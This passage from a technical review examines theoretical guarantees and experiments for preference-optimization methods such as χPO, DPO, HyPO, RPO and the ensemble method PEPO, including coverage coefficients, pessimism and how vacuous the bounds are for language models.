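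The search over $\alpha$ also only partly supports the advice. The theory gives a better rate for $\alpha = 1$ ($n^{-1/2}$) than for $\alpha = 1/4$ ($n^{-1/5}$), but the tuned runs nearly always used $\alpha = 1/4$. Penalizing a power of the ratio and not just its logarithm may still be a sound idea, but ease of optimization seems to have mattered more than the rate in choosing the power. Whether a vacuous bound can still rank two methods correctly is a separate question.

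### Extensions and later tests

The Square χPO variant of Zhou and colleagues has the same assumptions as χPO and, with clean labels, the same bound, which is just as vacuous for large networks. It also covers the case where a developer protects labelers' privacy by flipping each label at random with a known probability before storing it. If that probability is 27%, which corresponds to a privacy parameter of 1, the bound grows by a factor of 2.2 and the data requirement by a factor of 4.7. The earlier limit of 425 on $\log|\Pi|$ then falls to about 91 under the same conditions.

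If a share $q$ of the labels comes from an arbitrary source, the bound contains a term proportional to $\sqrt q$ that more data can't remove. With $R_{\max} = 1$, $V_{\max} = 2$ and $C = 1$, again ignoring constants, that term alone exceeds 1 once $q$ is above 0.46%. Zhou and colleagues believe that a better analysis would replace $\sqrt q$ with $q$, which would raise the threshold to 6.8%. They also prove a result for protecting prompts and responses as well as labels, but its algorithm draws a policy at random from the whole class, with probabilities that depend on each policy's loss. They acknowledge that this isn't computationally efficient and treat it as a theoretical benchmark.

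The paper is mainly theoretical, and Zhou and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept, so their guarantees add little to the evidence on whether χPO beats a well-tuned DPO on language models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) later compares χPO with a new method on language models, using AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions. χPO loses its guarantee in that setting because the policy that generated the data is unknown.

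## The KL penalty in theory: failure results and guarantees

Huang and colleagues support their case for the χ² penalty by claiming that the reverse KL penalty is provably suboptimal. They cite two earlier papers and give a proof of their own, but neither earlier paper quite establishes the claim. One analyzes a learner with no KL penalty, and the other proves that DPO can fail where the two-stage method, with the same penalty, has a guarantee. Theorists have since proved unusually fast learning rates for KL-penalized methods. These theorems are compatible because they describe different learners, assume different kinds of coverage and measure different errors.

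### Maximum likelihood with and without pessimism

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied a linear reward, $r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ turns a prompt and a response into a fixed list of $d$ numbers, such as a pretrained network's activations just before its last layer. They fit $\theta$ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood and then always choose the response with the highest fitted reward. They constructed a problem with four responses where this greedy policy's reward is, on average, at least 0.1 below the best policy's for any number of comparisons above one.

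A simpler case shows how more data can fail to help. Suppose response A is the best, B is worse than A by 1, and the data compare A with a third response many times but with B only once. B wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the win is most probable under the largest reward gap in B's favor that the model allows, so maximum likelihood ranks B first and the greedy policy always answers B. The average loss is about 0.27, however often the data compare A with the third response.

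Zhu and colleagues' remedy carries the bandit's low estimates over to whole policies. It scores each policy by the lowest value that any $\theta$ in a region around the estimate gives it:

$$\hat J(\pi) = (\bar\phi_\pi - v)^\top\hat\theta \;-\; f\,\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi - v)\big\|.$$

In this formula, $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, $\Sigma$ records which feature differences the comparisons have tested, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The factor $f$ sets the size of the region and shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$. The reference vector $v$ is needed because comparisons reveal only differences between features. A policy receives a large deduction if its features point in a direction the data rarely tested.

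The learner that maximizes this score has a single-policy guarantee. Its shortfall is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ times the same norm computed for the comparator. Coverage here therefore depends on feature directions rather than probability ratios. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

They simulated both learners with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each setting 100 times. As the data grew, the error in the estimated parameters shrank and the pessimistic policy's shortfall fell toward zero, but the greedy policy did not improve. The simulation used the four-response problem from their proof, so it confirms the mathematics but does not show how common such problems are.

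The greedy learner has no KL penalty, and adding one changes the outcome. Under the exponential solution, a response with reference probability $p$ that the proxy places $g$ above the rest takes over the policy roughly when

$$\beta < \frac{g}{\log(1/p)}.$$

Suppose B has reference probability 1/2,000 and its fitted reward exceeds A's by 2. The KL penalty then keeps the policy from favoring B over A as long as $\beta$ is above 0.26. For a response with reference probability one in a million, the threshold is still 0.14. The penalty can therefore protect against overrated rare responses, but the $\beta$ required depends on the reward error, which the developer can't see, and a response's rarity helps only logarithmically.

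Zhu and colleagues remark that their analysis gives a rationale for penalties that keep the policy close to the original one, since such penalties act as a form of pessimism. Huang and colleagues cite the same paper as showing that the performance of PPO and DPO depends on the coverage of the worst policy. The theorem establishes neither claim, because Zhu and colleagues assumed a greedy policy, and they acknowledge that a fuller theory would have to include the fine-tuning step. Their extension to nonlinear rewards also leaves an error term that more data does not remove, so the guarantee is weaker for a reward network trained end to end.

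### Where DPO can lose track of probability

In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), Song, Swamy and colleagues compare DPO with the two-stage method. They score a policy by its expected true reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference policy. Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) \le C_{\text{glo}}$ for every policy and every response. They prove that when this condition fails, a DPO policy can match the hidden reward almost perfectly on the reference policy's responses and still score minus infinity.

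The construction uses three responses, the third of which the reference policy never gives. The best policy $\pi^*$ divides its probability between the first two. A second policy multiplies both of these probabilities by $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$, which is slightly below 1, and gives the remaining probability to the third response. Its implicit reward is off by exactly $\sqrt\varepsilon$ on each of the first two responses, so its mean squared error is only $\varepsilon$. But its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, because the reference policy gives the third response probability zero.

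With $\sqrt\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the third response receives 18% of the probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected true reward falls by at most 0.18, and this loss goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. The infinite loss comes entirely from the KL term in the objective and requires a reference probability of exactly zero, which a language model's output layer does not produce. With a reference probability of $10^{-30}$, the third response would add about 12 nats to the same policy's KL divergence, lowering the objective by 0.61.

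But Song and colleagues deliberately favored DPO by assuming that its implicit reward is accurate in absolute terms, not only in its differences. A policy that scales the first two responses' probabilities down to 1% of their values under $\pi^*$ and puts the remaining 99% on the third response gets every difference right. Its true reward can be as bad as the third response's, so DPO can also fail on plain reward under the weaker, more realistic assumption that only the differences are accurate.

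Song and colleagues also prove that global coverage is sufficient, with a shortfall of at most a constant times $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Every model that gives each response nonzero probability satisfies global coverage for some finite $C_{\text{glo}}$, but $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least one over the probability of the least likely response.

### What sampling from the current policy adds

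The two-stage method needs less coverage if the reward model's outputs never exceed $R'$ in absolute value, which developers can ensure by clipping them. The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is then at most $2R'/\beta$, so the data only have to cover policies within that distance, and the bound uses the coefficient for this smaller set, $C_{\text{kl}}$, instead of $C_{\text{glo}}$. DPO has no similar limit, because its implicit reward is a log ratio that can grow without bound on responses outside the data. Song and colleagues call the two-stage method "online", meaning that training samples responses from the current policy, although the human labels stay fixed.

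The smaller set is still very large at realistic penalty strengths. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the limit is 40 nats. A policy that always gives one response with reference probability $e^{-40}$ lies within it, and its probability ratio is about $2\times10^{17}$. With ratios this large, Song and colleagues' bound is vacuous in the usual sense, although they describe it as never vacuous because $C_{\text{kl}}$ is always finite. Because the ratios can be so large, they conjecture that the two-stage method with a reverse KL penalty cannot have a useful single-policy guarantee.

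Their practical proposal, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), keeps DPO's loss and adds an explicit reverse KL penalty with its own weight $\lambda$. It estimates the penalty from two responses per prompt, sampled from the current policy during training, and needs no reward model or new labels. Song and colleagues trained Pythia models on the Reddit summaries for one epoch and had GPT-4 compare summaries of 600 posts. They also trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses to general instructions. For the summaries, the table gives means and standard deviations over three seeds.

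| Measurement | Before training | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1.4B model: win rate (%) | – | 42.2 ± 2.5 | 46.4 ± 2.4 |
| Summaries, 1.4B model: KL divergence (nats) | – | 44.9 ± 1.3 | 27.1 ± 2.3 |
| Summaries, 2.8B model: win rate (%) | – | 44.4 ± 0.4 | 50.5 ± 1.9 |
| Summaries, 2.8B model: KL divergence (nats) | – | 69.0 ± 3.1 | 49.0 ± 4.2 |
| Chat: MT-Bench average | 8.10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |
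| Chat: AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | 26.0 | 28.4 | 30.7 |

HyPO's advantage on summaries is clear for the larger model and about two standard errors for the smaller one. But a reward model trained on the same comparisons scored the larger model's summaries 2.51 under HyPO and 2.43 under DPO, and that difference is within the noise. On MT-Bench, HyPO only matched the model it started from, while DPO made that model worse.

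The theory correctly predicts HyPO's lower KL divergence, but it doesn't predict the higher win rate, and the test can't show what caused it. Both methods used $\beta = 0.05$, and HyPO added a second penalty, so it was more heavily regularized. Song and colleagues did not report DPO at a larger $\beta$, so, as in the χPO experiment, the improvement could come from the strength of the regularization or from its design. In the chat test, HyPO also had a length penalty that DPO lacked, and an epoch took 18 hours, compared with 3 for DPO. Even the lowest KL divergence in the table, 27 nats, implies a coverage coefficient of at least $5\times10^{11}$, so all four summarization policies were far outside the region where coverage bounds are informative.

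Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO's win rates were still lower than those PPO had reached in a similar setup. They suggest that a separately learned reward model may generalize better than DPO's implicit one, which a theory based only on coverage would not account for.

Collecting new labels as well as new responses makes a larger theoretical difference. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove that any method that uses only comparisons of the initial policy's responses needs, in the worst case, at least a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ times a coverage coefficient to bring the estimated parameters within $\epsilon$ of the target. A version of DPO that collects new comparisons from its current policy in each round needs a number proportional to only $\log(1/\epsilon)$ times the same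 coefficient. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, $1/\epsilon^2$ is 10,000 and $\log(1/\epsilon)$ is about 4.6.

The lower bound holds for every way of using the data, so no penalty can avoid it. Fresh comparisons help because each round's policy covers the target better than the last. Kim and colleagues prove this for policies that are linear in known features. Each batch must be larger than the coverage coefficient, which can grow exponentially with the distance between the initial policy and the target. They also report that DPO with fresh comparisons beat ordinary DPO in language model training.

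### A fine-tuning loss derived from a game

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, add pessimism to DPO in a way that is easy to implement. They begin with a game between a policy and an adversary who chooses the reward. With $L(r)$ for the average negative log-likelihood of the comparisons under reward $r$, and with the KL penalty included, the game is

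$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\;\; L(r) + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

The adversary chooses a reward that fits the comparisons but gives the policy a low score. It has little freedom where the comparisons determine the reward, but elsewhere it can assign a low reward, so the policy gains nothing by moving there. The data cover the baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ well, and subtracting its reward removes the zero point, which the comparisons leave undetermined. The weight $\alpha$ sets the degree of pessimism.

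Now suppose that the players can swap turns, so that the adversary chooses $r$ first. For a fixed reward, the best policy is the exponential solution $\pi_r$, and its penalized value is $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_r(x)]$. Since $\beta\log\pi_r = \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}} + r - \beta\log Z_r$, the terms in the bracket reduce to the baseline's average of $-\beta\log\pi_r(y\mid x)$, plus a constant. Writing the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does, turns $L(r)$ into the DPO loss, and the game becomes

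$$\min_{\pi}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) - \alpha\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The second term is a supervised fine-tuning loss on the baseline's responses. In practice, a developer can use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline, which makes the method DPO plus imitation of those responses. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

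They also explain why tuning $\beta$ in DPO can't have the same effect as adding a fine-tuning loss. The gradient for each comparison points in the direction that raises the winner's log probability relative to the loser's, and $\beta$ changes only its size. Lowering both probabilities by the same factor doesn't change the DPO loss, but the fine-tuning loss adds a gradient that opposes such a change.

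In their illustration, responses a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and reference probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The data contain one comparison, in which a beats b. Any policy that never gives b minimizes the DPO loss, including one that gives a and c half the time each. Adding $\log\pi(a)$ to the objective, as RPO does, makes the best policy always answer a. But under Bradley-Terry, b would win 38% of such comparisons, and RPO would then always answer b, whose reward of 0.5 is below the reference policy's average of 0.675. The added term stops the policy from drifting toward responses outside the data, but it doesn't protect against noise in the labels.

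The guarantee for the game holds against any comparator and concerns plain true reward:

$$J(\pi_{\text{cp}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; C_{\text{cov}}^2\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{R}}}{n}},$$

where $\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{R}}$ measures the complexity of the reward class and $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well the comparisons cover the comparator. Liu and colleagues define this coefficient themselves, so its square can't be set directly against the $\sqrt{C(\pi_{\text{cp}})}$ in χPO's bound. In one respect their setting is more realistic than χPO's, because the compared responses can come from any distribution and need not come from the reference policy.

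### The swap that needs convexity

The theorem applies to the game, but developers would train with the loss, which is equivalent only if the players can swap turns without changing the result. The standard condition for this is that the reward class is convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its rewards. The corresponding policy class must then contain $\sqrt{\pi_1\pi_2}$, rescaled to sum to one, for any two of its policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. A network of fixed size generally can't represent the average of two other networks of that size. Liu and colleagues describe their conditions as mild, whereas Huang and colleagues call the convexity assumption restrictive and say it does not hold for large language models.

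Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity, DPO with the fine-tuning loss has no single-policy guarantee. Their lower bound builds on the four-response problem where plain DPO fails, in which the two candidate rewards differ only on two rare responses missing from the data. The two candidate policies are identical except that $a_1$ and $a_2$ are exchanged, and the reference policy gives $a_1$ and $a_2$ equal probability. With the reference policy as the baseline, the fine-tuning loss is therefore the same for both candidates at every $\alpha$, so it can't break the tie that the comparisons leave.

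Adding the average of the two rewards to the class changes the result. The average fits the comparisons exactly as well as either candidate, but its policy has a lower fine-tuning loss, so any positive $\alpha$ selects it. The table shows the results at $\beta = 0.1$ and $n = 100$ when the tie is broken in favor of the wrong reward.

| Method | Reward class | Share of $a_0$ | Share of worthless $a_2$ | Shortfall |
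|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, with or without the fine-tuning loss | The two candidates | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.299 |
| DPO with the fine-tuning loss | The two candidates and all their averages | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| The original game | The two candidates | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

The last row shows that the game itself does not require convexity here. In the game, the policy is chosen first and has to do well under both rewards, so it favors $a_0$, which earns 0.5 under each. After the swap, the learner settles on one reward and then optimizes a policy for it.

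The fine-tuning loss is also a weak penalty when treated as a measure of distance, apart from the game. When the baseline is the reference policy, the loss equals the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, up to a constant. The earlier policy that moves a tenth of its probability to a one-in-a-million response has a forward KL divergence of 0.11 nats, compared with 1.06 for reverse KL. Huang and colleagues found the failure surprising because an online method that subtracts the same term to encourage exploration has guarantees for general classes without a convexity condition.

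### What Liu and colleagues measured

Liu and colleagues tested RPO on 7-billion-parameter chat models, following the training setups of Zephyr-7b-beta and Zephyr-7b-gemma. The first setup uses UltraFeedback and the second a smaller mixture of preference data. They report that RPO consistently outperformed DPO on prompts like those in training, on MT-Bench and on AlpacaEval 2. None of these tests has a gold reward, so they can't show directly that RPO overoptimizes less. A later paper on ensembles also used RPO as a baseline, and its results belong with the other ensemble tests.

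Their more direct evidence is that the probability of the preferred responses in the dataset fell substantially during training under DPO, and that RPO greatly reduced the fall. But when those responses are the baseline, RPO's added loss directly rewards raising their probability, so this result mainly confirms that the optimizer worked.

Falling probabilities aren't always a sign of damage, either. Song and colleagues describe three responses with features $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$, a uniform reference policy, and data that compare only the first two. If the reward is linear with weights 1 and 10, the responses are worth 1, 5.5 and 10. The comparisons determine the difference between the weights, which is enough to infer that the third response is best. At $\beta = 1$, DPO raises its probability from 33% to 99% and lowers the probabilities of both responses in the data,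 which is the right thing to do. (The published example has the weights in the opposite order, which would make the unseen response the worst one.)

They then simulated both situations. With 100 responses described by 16 features, and comparisons among only the first 50, DPO and the two-stage method both raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. With 500 responses that shared no features, DPO also moved probability to responses outside the data, but the comparisons gave no information about their quality. Zhu and colleagues' feature-based coverage can distinguish these cases, but a probability ratio can't.

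### Fast rates and the error they measure

Since 2025, several groups have proved results that seem to favor the reverse KL penalty. In ordinary theory, getting within $\epsilon$ of the best policy takes a number of samples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. With a KL penalty, the number can be proportional to $1/\epsilon$, so halving the error takes twice the data instead of four times. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) lists such results for bandits, preference learning and games. In bandits, one group used a pessimistic reward estimate and proved matching upper and lower bounds, while other groups got the fast rate in their settings without explicit pessimism.

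Hao and colleagues extend the fast rate to Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation and updates it one recorded step at a time. Their setting has finite tables of situations and actions, and they assume only that the data cover the policy that is optimal with the penalty included. They analyze one version without pessimism and one that lowers the estimates for rarely recorded actions. Writing $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, $H$ for the number of decisions, $S$ and $A$ for the numbers of situations and actions, and $C^*_\beta$ for the coverage of the penalized optimum, the sample sizes are, up to logarithmic factors,

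$$\underbrace{\frac{e^{H(H+1)/\beta}\,H^8 S A\, C^*_\beta}{\beta\,\epsilon}}_{\text{without pessimism}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{H^7 S A\, C^*_\beta}{\beta\,\epsilon}}_{\text{with pessimism}}.$$

The KL penalty alone is enough for the $1/\epsilon$ rate, but the formula has an exponential factor, which is $e^{40}$, or about $2\times10^{17}$, for a single decision with $\beta = 0.05$. Adding pessimism removes this factor. Neither formula is usable for language models, because $A$ would be the number of possible responses.

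The fast rates depend on how these papers measure error. Write $J_\beta(\pi) = J(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the penalized objective and $\pi_\beta$ for the policy that maximizes it. For a single decision, an exact identity gives the shortfall on this objective, and when a small reward error $e$ is the only problem, a simple approximation follows:

$$J_\beta(\pi_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\beta}(e)}{2\beta}.$$

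The shortfall depends on the square of the error. Since the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the shortfall shrinks like $1/n$.

Proxy error can reduce plain reward much more than it reduces the penalized objective. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 0.5$. The penalized optimum gives the better response 88.1% of the time. If the proxy underestimates the difference in reward by 0.1, plain reward falls by 0.023 and the penalized objective by 0.0012. With an error of 0.01, the losses are 0.0021 and 0.00001. Cutting the error tenfold cuts the loss in plain reward about tenfold and the loss in the penalized objective about a hundredfold. Even with no proxy error, the expected reward of the penalized optimum is 0.119 lower than that of always giving the better response, and more data cannot remove this shortfall while $\beta$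 stays fixed.

The theorems in the table below therefore can't be ranked by their sample sizes alone.

| Method | Error measured on | Policies the data must cover | Data needed for error $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy policy, plain maximum likelihood | True reward | Covering the best policy is not enough | No amount suffices |
| Pessimistic maximum likelihood | True reward | The comparator | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
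| DPO | Penalized objective | Every policy | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| Two-stage method with reverse KL | Penalized objective | Policies within $2R'/\beta$ nats | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| Adversarial game | True reward | The comparator | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| KL-penalized Q-learning with pessimism | Penalized objective | The penalized optimum | $1/\epsilon$ |
| χPO | True reward | The comparator | $1/\epsilon^2$ |

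A guarantee on the penalized objective does imply one on plain reward, because for any comparator

$$J(\pi_{\text{cp}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big[J_\beta(\pi_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{cp}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

To make the right-hand side smaller than $\epsilon$, a developer has to shrink $\beta$ in proportion to $\epsilon$. The $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ term in the fast-rate sample size then scales as $1/\epsilon^2$, so the advantage over χPO's rate disappears.

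The coverage term also gets worse as $\beta$ shrinks. Suppose a developer wants a plain-reward shortfall of at most 0.1 against a comparator 2.3 nats from the reference, and allots half of it to each term. Then $\beta$ must be about 0.022. With rewards between 0 and 1, the reverse KL optimum at that $\beta$ can make a response up to $10^{20}$ times as likely as the reference policy does, while the mixed χ² penalty's optimum can make it at most 47 times as likely. Pessimism removes the explicit exponential from the sample size of Hao and colleagues, but $C^*_\beta$ can reintroduce one.

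This matters most when the best responses are rare. In the four-response problem at $\beta = 0.1$, the reverse KL optimum under the true reward gives the rare good response 60% of the time, 119 times its reference probability. A guarantee for the penalized objective requires data that cover this policy. Under χPO's theorem, the developer can choose a different comparator, the policy that always gives $a_0$, whose coverage coefficient is only 2.

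Penalized error also favors each method on its own objective. In the two-response example with the true rewards known exactly and $\beta = 0.5$, the reverse KL policy gives the better response 88% of the time and the χPO policy 74% of the time. Each has zero error on the objective it was built for. On the KL-penalized objective, χPO falls short by 0.037. On plain reward, the reverse KL policy falls short of the best policy by 0.12 and χPO by 0.26. This ranking is little evidence about overoptimization, because the proxy has no errors to exploit and the χ² penalty is stronger at the same $\beta$.

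## Pessimism through ensembles: PEPO and reward-model ensembles

The penalties described so far measure risk by distance from the reference policy, but developers often train on comparisons of other models' responses. In UltraFeedback, each prompt has four responses from a pool of language models that includes GPT-4, and outsiders can't compute GPT-4's probabilities. GPT-4 also scored the responses, and the version most people train on pairs the highest-scoring response with one of the other three.

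Another way to be cautious is to train several models and distrust any response on which they disagree. Barla, Nevali, Viano and Cevher apply this idea to DPO in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, and call their method Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO). They compare it with χPO and with DPO plus the fine-tuning loss that Liu and colleagues derived. Earlier studies of reward-model ensembles measured gold reward, which helps with questions that PEPO's win rates leave open.

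### When the data come from another policy

Barla and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-armed bandit whose average rewards are 1, 1.5 and 1. In one version, the arms have probabilities 0.04, 0.93 and 0.03 under both the data distribution and the reference policy. The best arm then has a coverage coefficient of 1.08, and the other two have 25 and 33. χPO and PEPO both beat DPO, which can overrate the two rarely pulled arms.

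In the other version, the data stay the same, but the reference policy has probabilities of 0.00025, 0.00025 and 0.9995. PEPO still works, while χPO and DPO fail. DPO fails for the same reason as before, but χPO would fail even with perfect reward estimates. At the test's $\beta$ of 0.001 and the true reward gap of 0.5, the optimal policy under χPO's mixed penalty pulls the best arm only 12% of the time. The penalty treats the first two arms as equally risky because they have the same reference probability, although the data contain 23 times as many pulls of the best arm as of the first.

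The best arm appears in the data 3,720 times as often as it would under the reference policy. Text can easily produce a ratio this large. A 100-token response has the same ratio if the model that wrote it gives each token about 1.086 times the probability that the reference policy does.

### How PEPO combines its policies

PEPO splits the comparisons into $L$ disjoint subsets and trains one policy on each. The policies share a frozen model, and each has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights that adds about 1% to the parameter count. Each policy minimizes DPO's loss with a positive constant $\lambda$ added to the difference in implicit reward between the winner and the loser. With $\lambda$ added, a smaller difference is enough to account for a recorded win, so the fitted differences are smaller.

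PEPO scores a response by the lowest implicit reward that any member gives it. Putting that score into the exponential solution for the KL-penalized objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x) = \frac{\min_{\ell}\,\pi_\ell(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}}{\sum_{y'}\min_{\ell}\,\pi_\ell(y'\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}}.$$

The offset $\zeta_\ell(x)$ is member $\ell$'s average log ratio on the other subsets' responses to the same prompt. It gives the members' implicit rewards a common zero point, so that the lowest one is meaningful. A new prompt has no recorded responses to average over, so the offset is undefined for most prompts that users send.

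Leaving out the offsets, suppose one ensemble member gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05. The minima are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, which rescale to 0.77, 0.15 and 0.08. Averaging the members would give 0.55, 0.275 and 0.175. Taking the minimum favors the response that has high probability under both members.

Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so Barla and colleagues use rejection sampling. They draw a response from one member and accept it with probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives it, divided by the probability from the member that drew it. The average acceptance rate is the sum of these minima over all responses, which is 65% in the example. It falls quickly as responses get longer. If two members choose between two tokens at each step, one with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 and the other with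 0.45 and 0.55, the rate is 90% for one token, 16% for 200 tokens and 0.15% for 1,000.

In the language model runs, the acceptance rate fell toward zero as the members trained for more epochs. The sampler kept reaching its limit of about 16 attempts, and one evaluation of 805 prompts took about 80 hours on a single GPU. Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could answer "I don't know" when the attempts run out. But with an acceptance rate this low, the model would also refuse prompts that each member could answer well.

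For its large experiments, the PEPO paper applies the minimum to each next-token probability and rescales after every token, which cuts the 80 hours to about 1.25. This version can be less pessimistic than taking the minimum over whole responses, although the paper describes it as even more pessimistic. Suppose two ensemble members agree that a response opens with P or Q with equal probability, and they agree on what follows P. After Q, one member gives two continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Over whole responses, the minima sum to 0.5 for responses that open with P and are 0.05 for each of the two that open with Q, so PEPO opens with P 83% of the time. Token by token, the minima after Q are 0.1 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.5 each. The policy then opens with Q half the time, because the rescaling removes the disagreement that should have made Q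 less likely.

Their proof for the token version treats the rescaled token probabilities as the exact solution for whole responses. This is valid only if the sum used for rescaling is the same after every prefix. The resulting bound also includes the average error of the token-level estimates, which they don't bound.

### The tabular theorem

The theorem for whole responses covers the tabular setting, in which the learner keeps a separate estimate for every pair of responses. There are $|\mathcal X|$ prompts and $|\mathcal A|$ possible responses, and $C^*$ is the comparator's coverage coefficient measured against whatever policy generated the data. Up to constants and logarithmic factors,

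$$J_\beta(\pi_{\text{cp}}) - J_\beta(\pi_{\text{out}}) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{C^*\,e^{R_{\max}}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2\,\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

PEPO's guarantee has advantages over earlier results, starting with the fact that the developer doesn't need to know which policy generated the data. The bound measures error on the KL-penalized objective, but it holds for every $\beta$ and doesn't grow as $\beta$ shrinks, so making $\beta$ tiny gives nearly the same guarantee for plain reward. χPO's tuned bound, by contrast, requires knowing the comparator's coverage.

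The proof sets $\lambda$ separately for each pair so that a member's estimate of the chance that $a$ beats $b$ is $w/(n+2)$, where $w$ is the number of times $a$ won and $n$ is the number of comparisons the member has seen. This estimate is slightly low, and it falls below the true probability at least a quarter of the time, however large $n$ is. Because the members learn from different data, the chance that all $L$ of them overestimate is at most $e^{-2L/7}$. When the lowest estimate is below the true probability for every pair, the bandit argument for pessimism applies, and the shortfall depends only on the error in the comparator's rewards.

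The $|\mathcal A|^2$ factor makes the bound useless for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ possible 50-token answers, so $|\mathcal A|^2$ is about $10^{470}$. For a single prompt with $R_{\max} = 1$, $C^* = 1$ and 100,000 comparisons, the bound is around $10^{233}$, while the largest possible reward loss is 1. The figure of about 1,500 for χPO is far smaller because that bound depends on the logarithm of the size of the policy class.

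PEPO avoids the all-policy coefficient, which is at least $|\mathcal A|$ because some answer must have probability $1/|\mathcal A|$ or less in the data. The theorem therefore removes a factor of at least $10^{235}$ from under the square root, but a factor of $10^{470}$ remains there.

The proof's conditions also differ from those of the experiments. For pessimism to hold for all pairs, the proof requires $L \ge \tfrac72\log(|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2/\delta)$, or about 3,800 ensemble members for one prompt and 50-token answers. Barla and colleagues trained two, three or four. With four, the proof allows up to a 32% chance that every member overestimates a given pair. The tabular formula also breaks down when each pair of responses appears only once, as in most preference data, because it gives the winner an estimated one-in-three chance of winning again. The experiments set $\lambda$ to 0.1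 for every pair, and changing it made no substantial difference.

### Win rates on AlpacaEval 2

Barla and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion on UltraFeedback. They then used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to choose between each trained model's answers and the starting model's answers to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. The table gives each method's settings and compares the conditions its theorem assumes with those of the test.

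| Method | Settings in the test | What its guarantee requires | Does the test meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta = 0.1$ | Data that cover every policy | No |
| χPO | $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 1$, $R_{\max} = 10$ | Data from the reference policy | No |
| DPO with a fine-tuning loss | Loss weight 0.005, all responses in the dataset as the baseline | A baseline that the data cover, and a convex reward class | Probably the first but not the second |
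| PEPO | $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.1$, two to four members | A table of responses and an ensemble of thousands | No |

PEPO beat both χPO and DPO with the fine-tuning loss on every model. Its best win rates against the starting model included 76.1 ± 1.5% and 87.2 ± 1.2%. Barla and colleagues attribute the result partly to the other two methods losing their guarantees on data that the reference policy didn't generate. This is right for χPO, but the fine-tuning loss needs only samples from its baseline, which the dataset supplies. The guarantee for DPO with that loss more likely fails because the problem isn't convex.

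DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply on all four models, while PEPO's stayed higher throughout, so stopping DPO at its best epoch would not close the gap. The gap was larger for Yi-34B-Chat and Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which began with the highest win rates against GPT-4, than for Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B. The comparison with χPO and the fine-tuning loss also used each method's best win rate, so overtrained baselines don't explain the result. However, the evaluators scored checkpoints only once per epoch, so DPO's true peak may lie between two of them.

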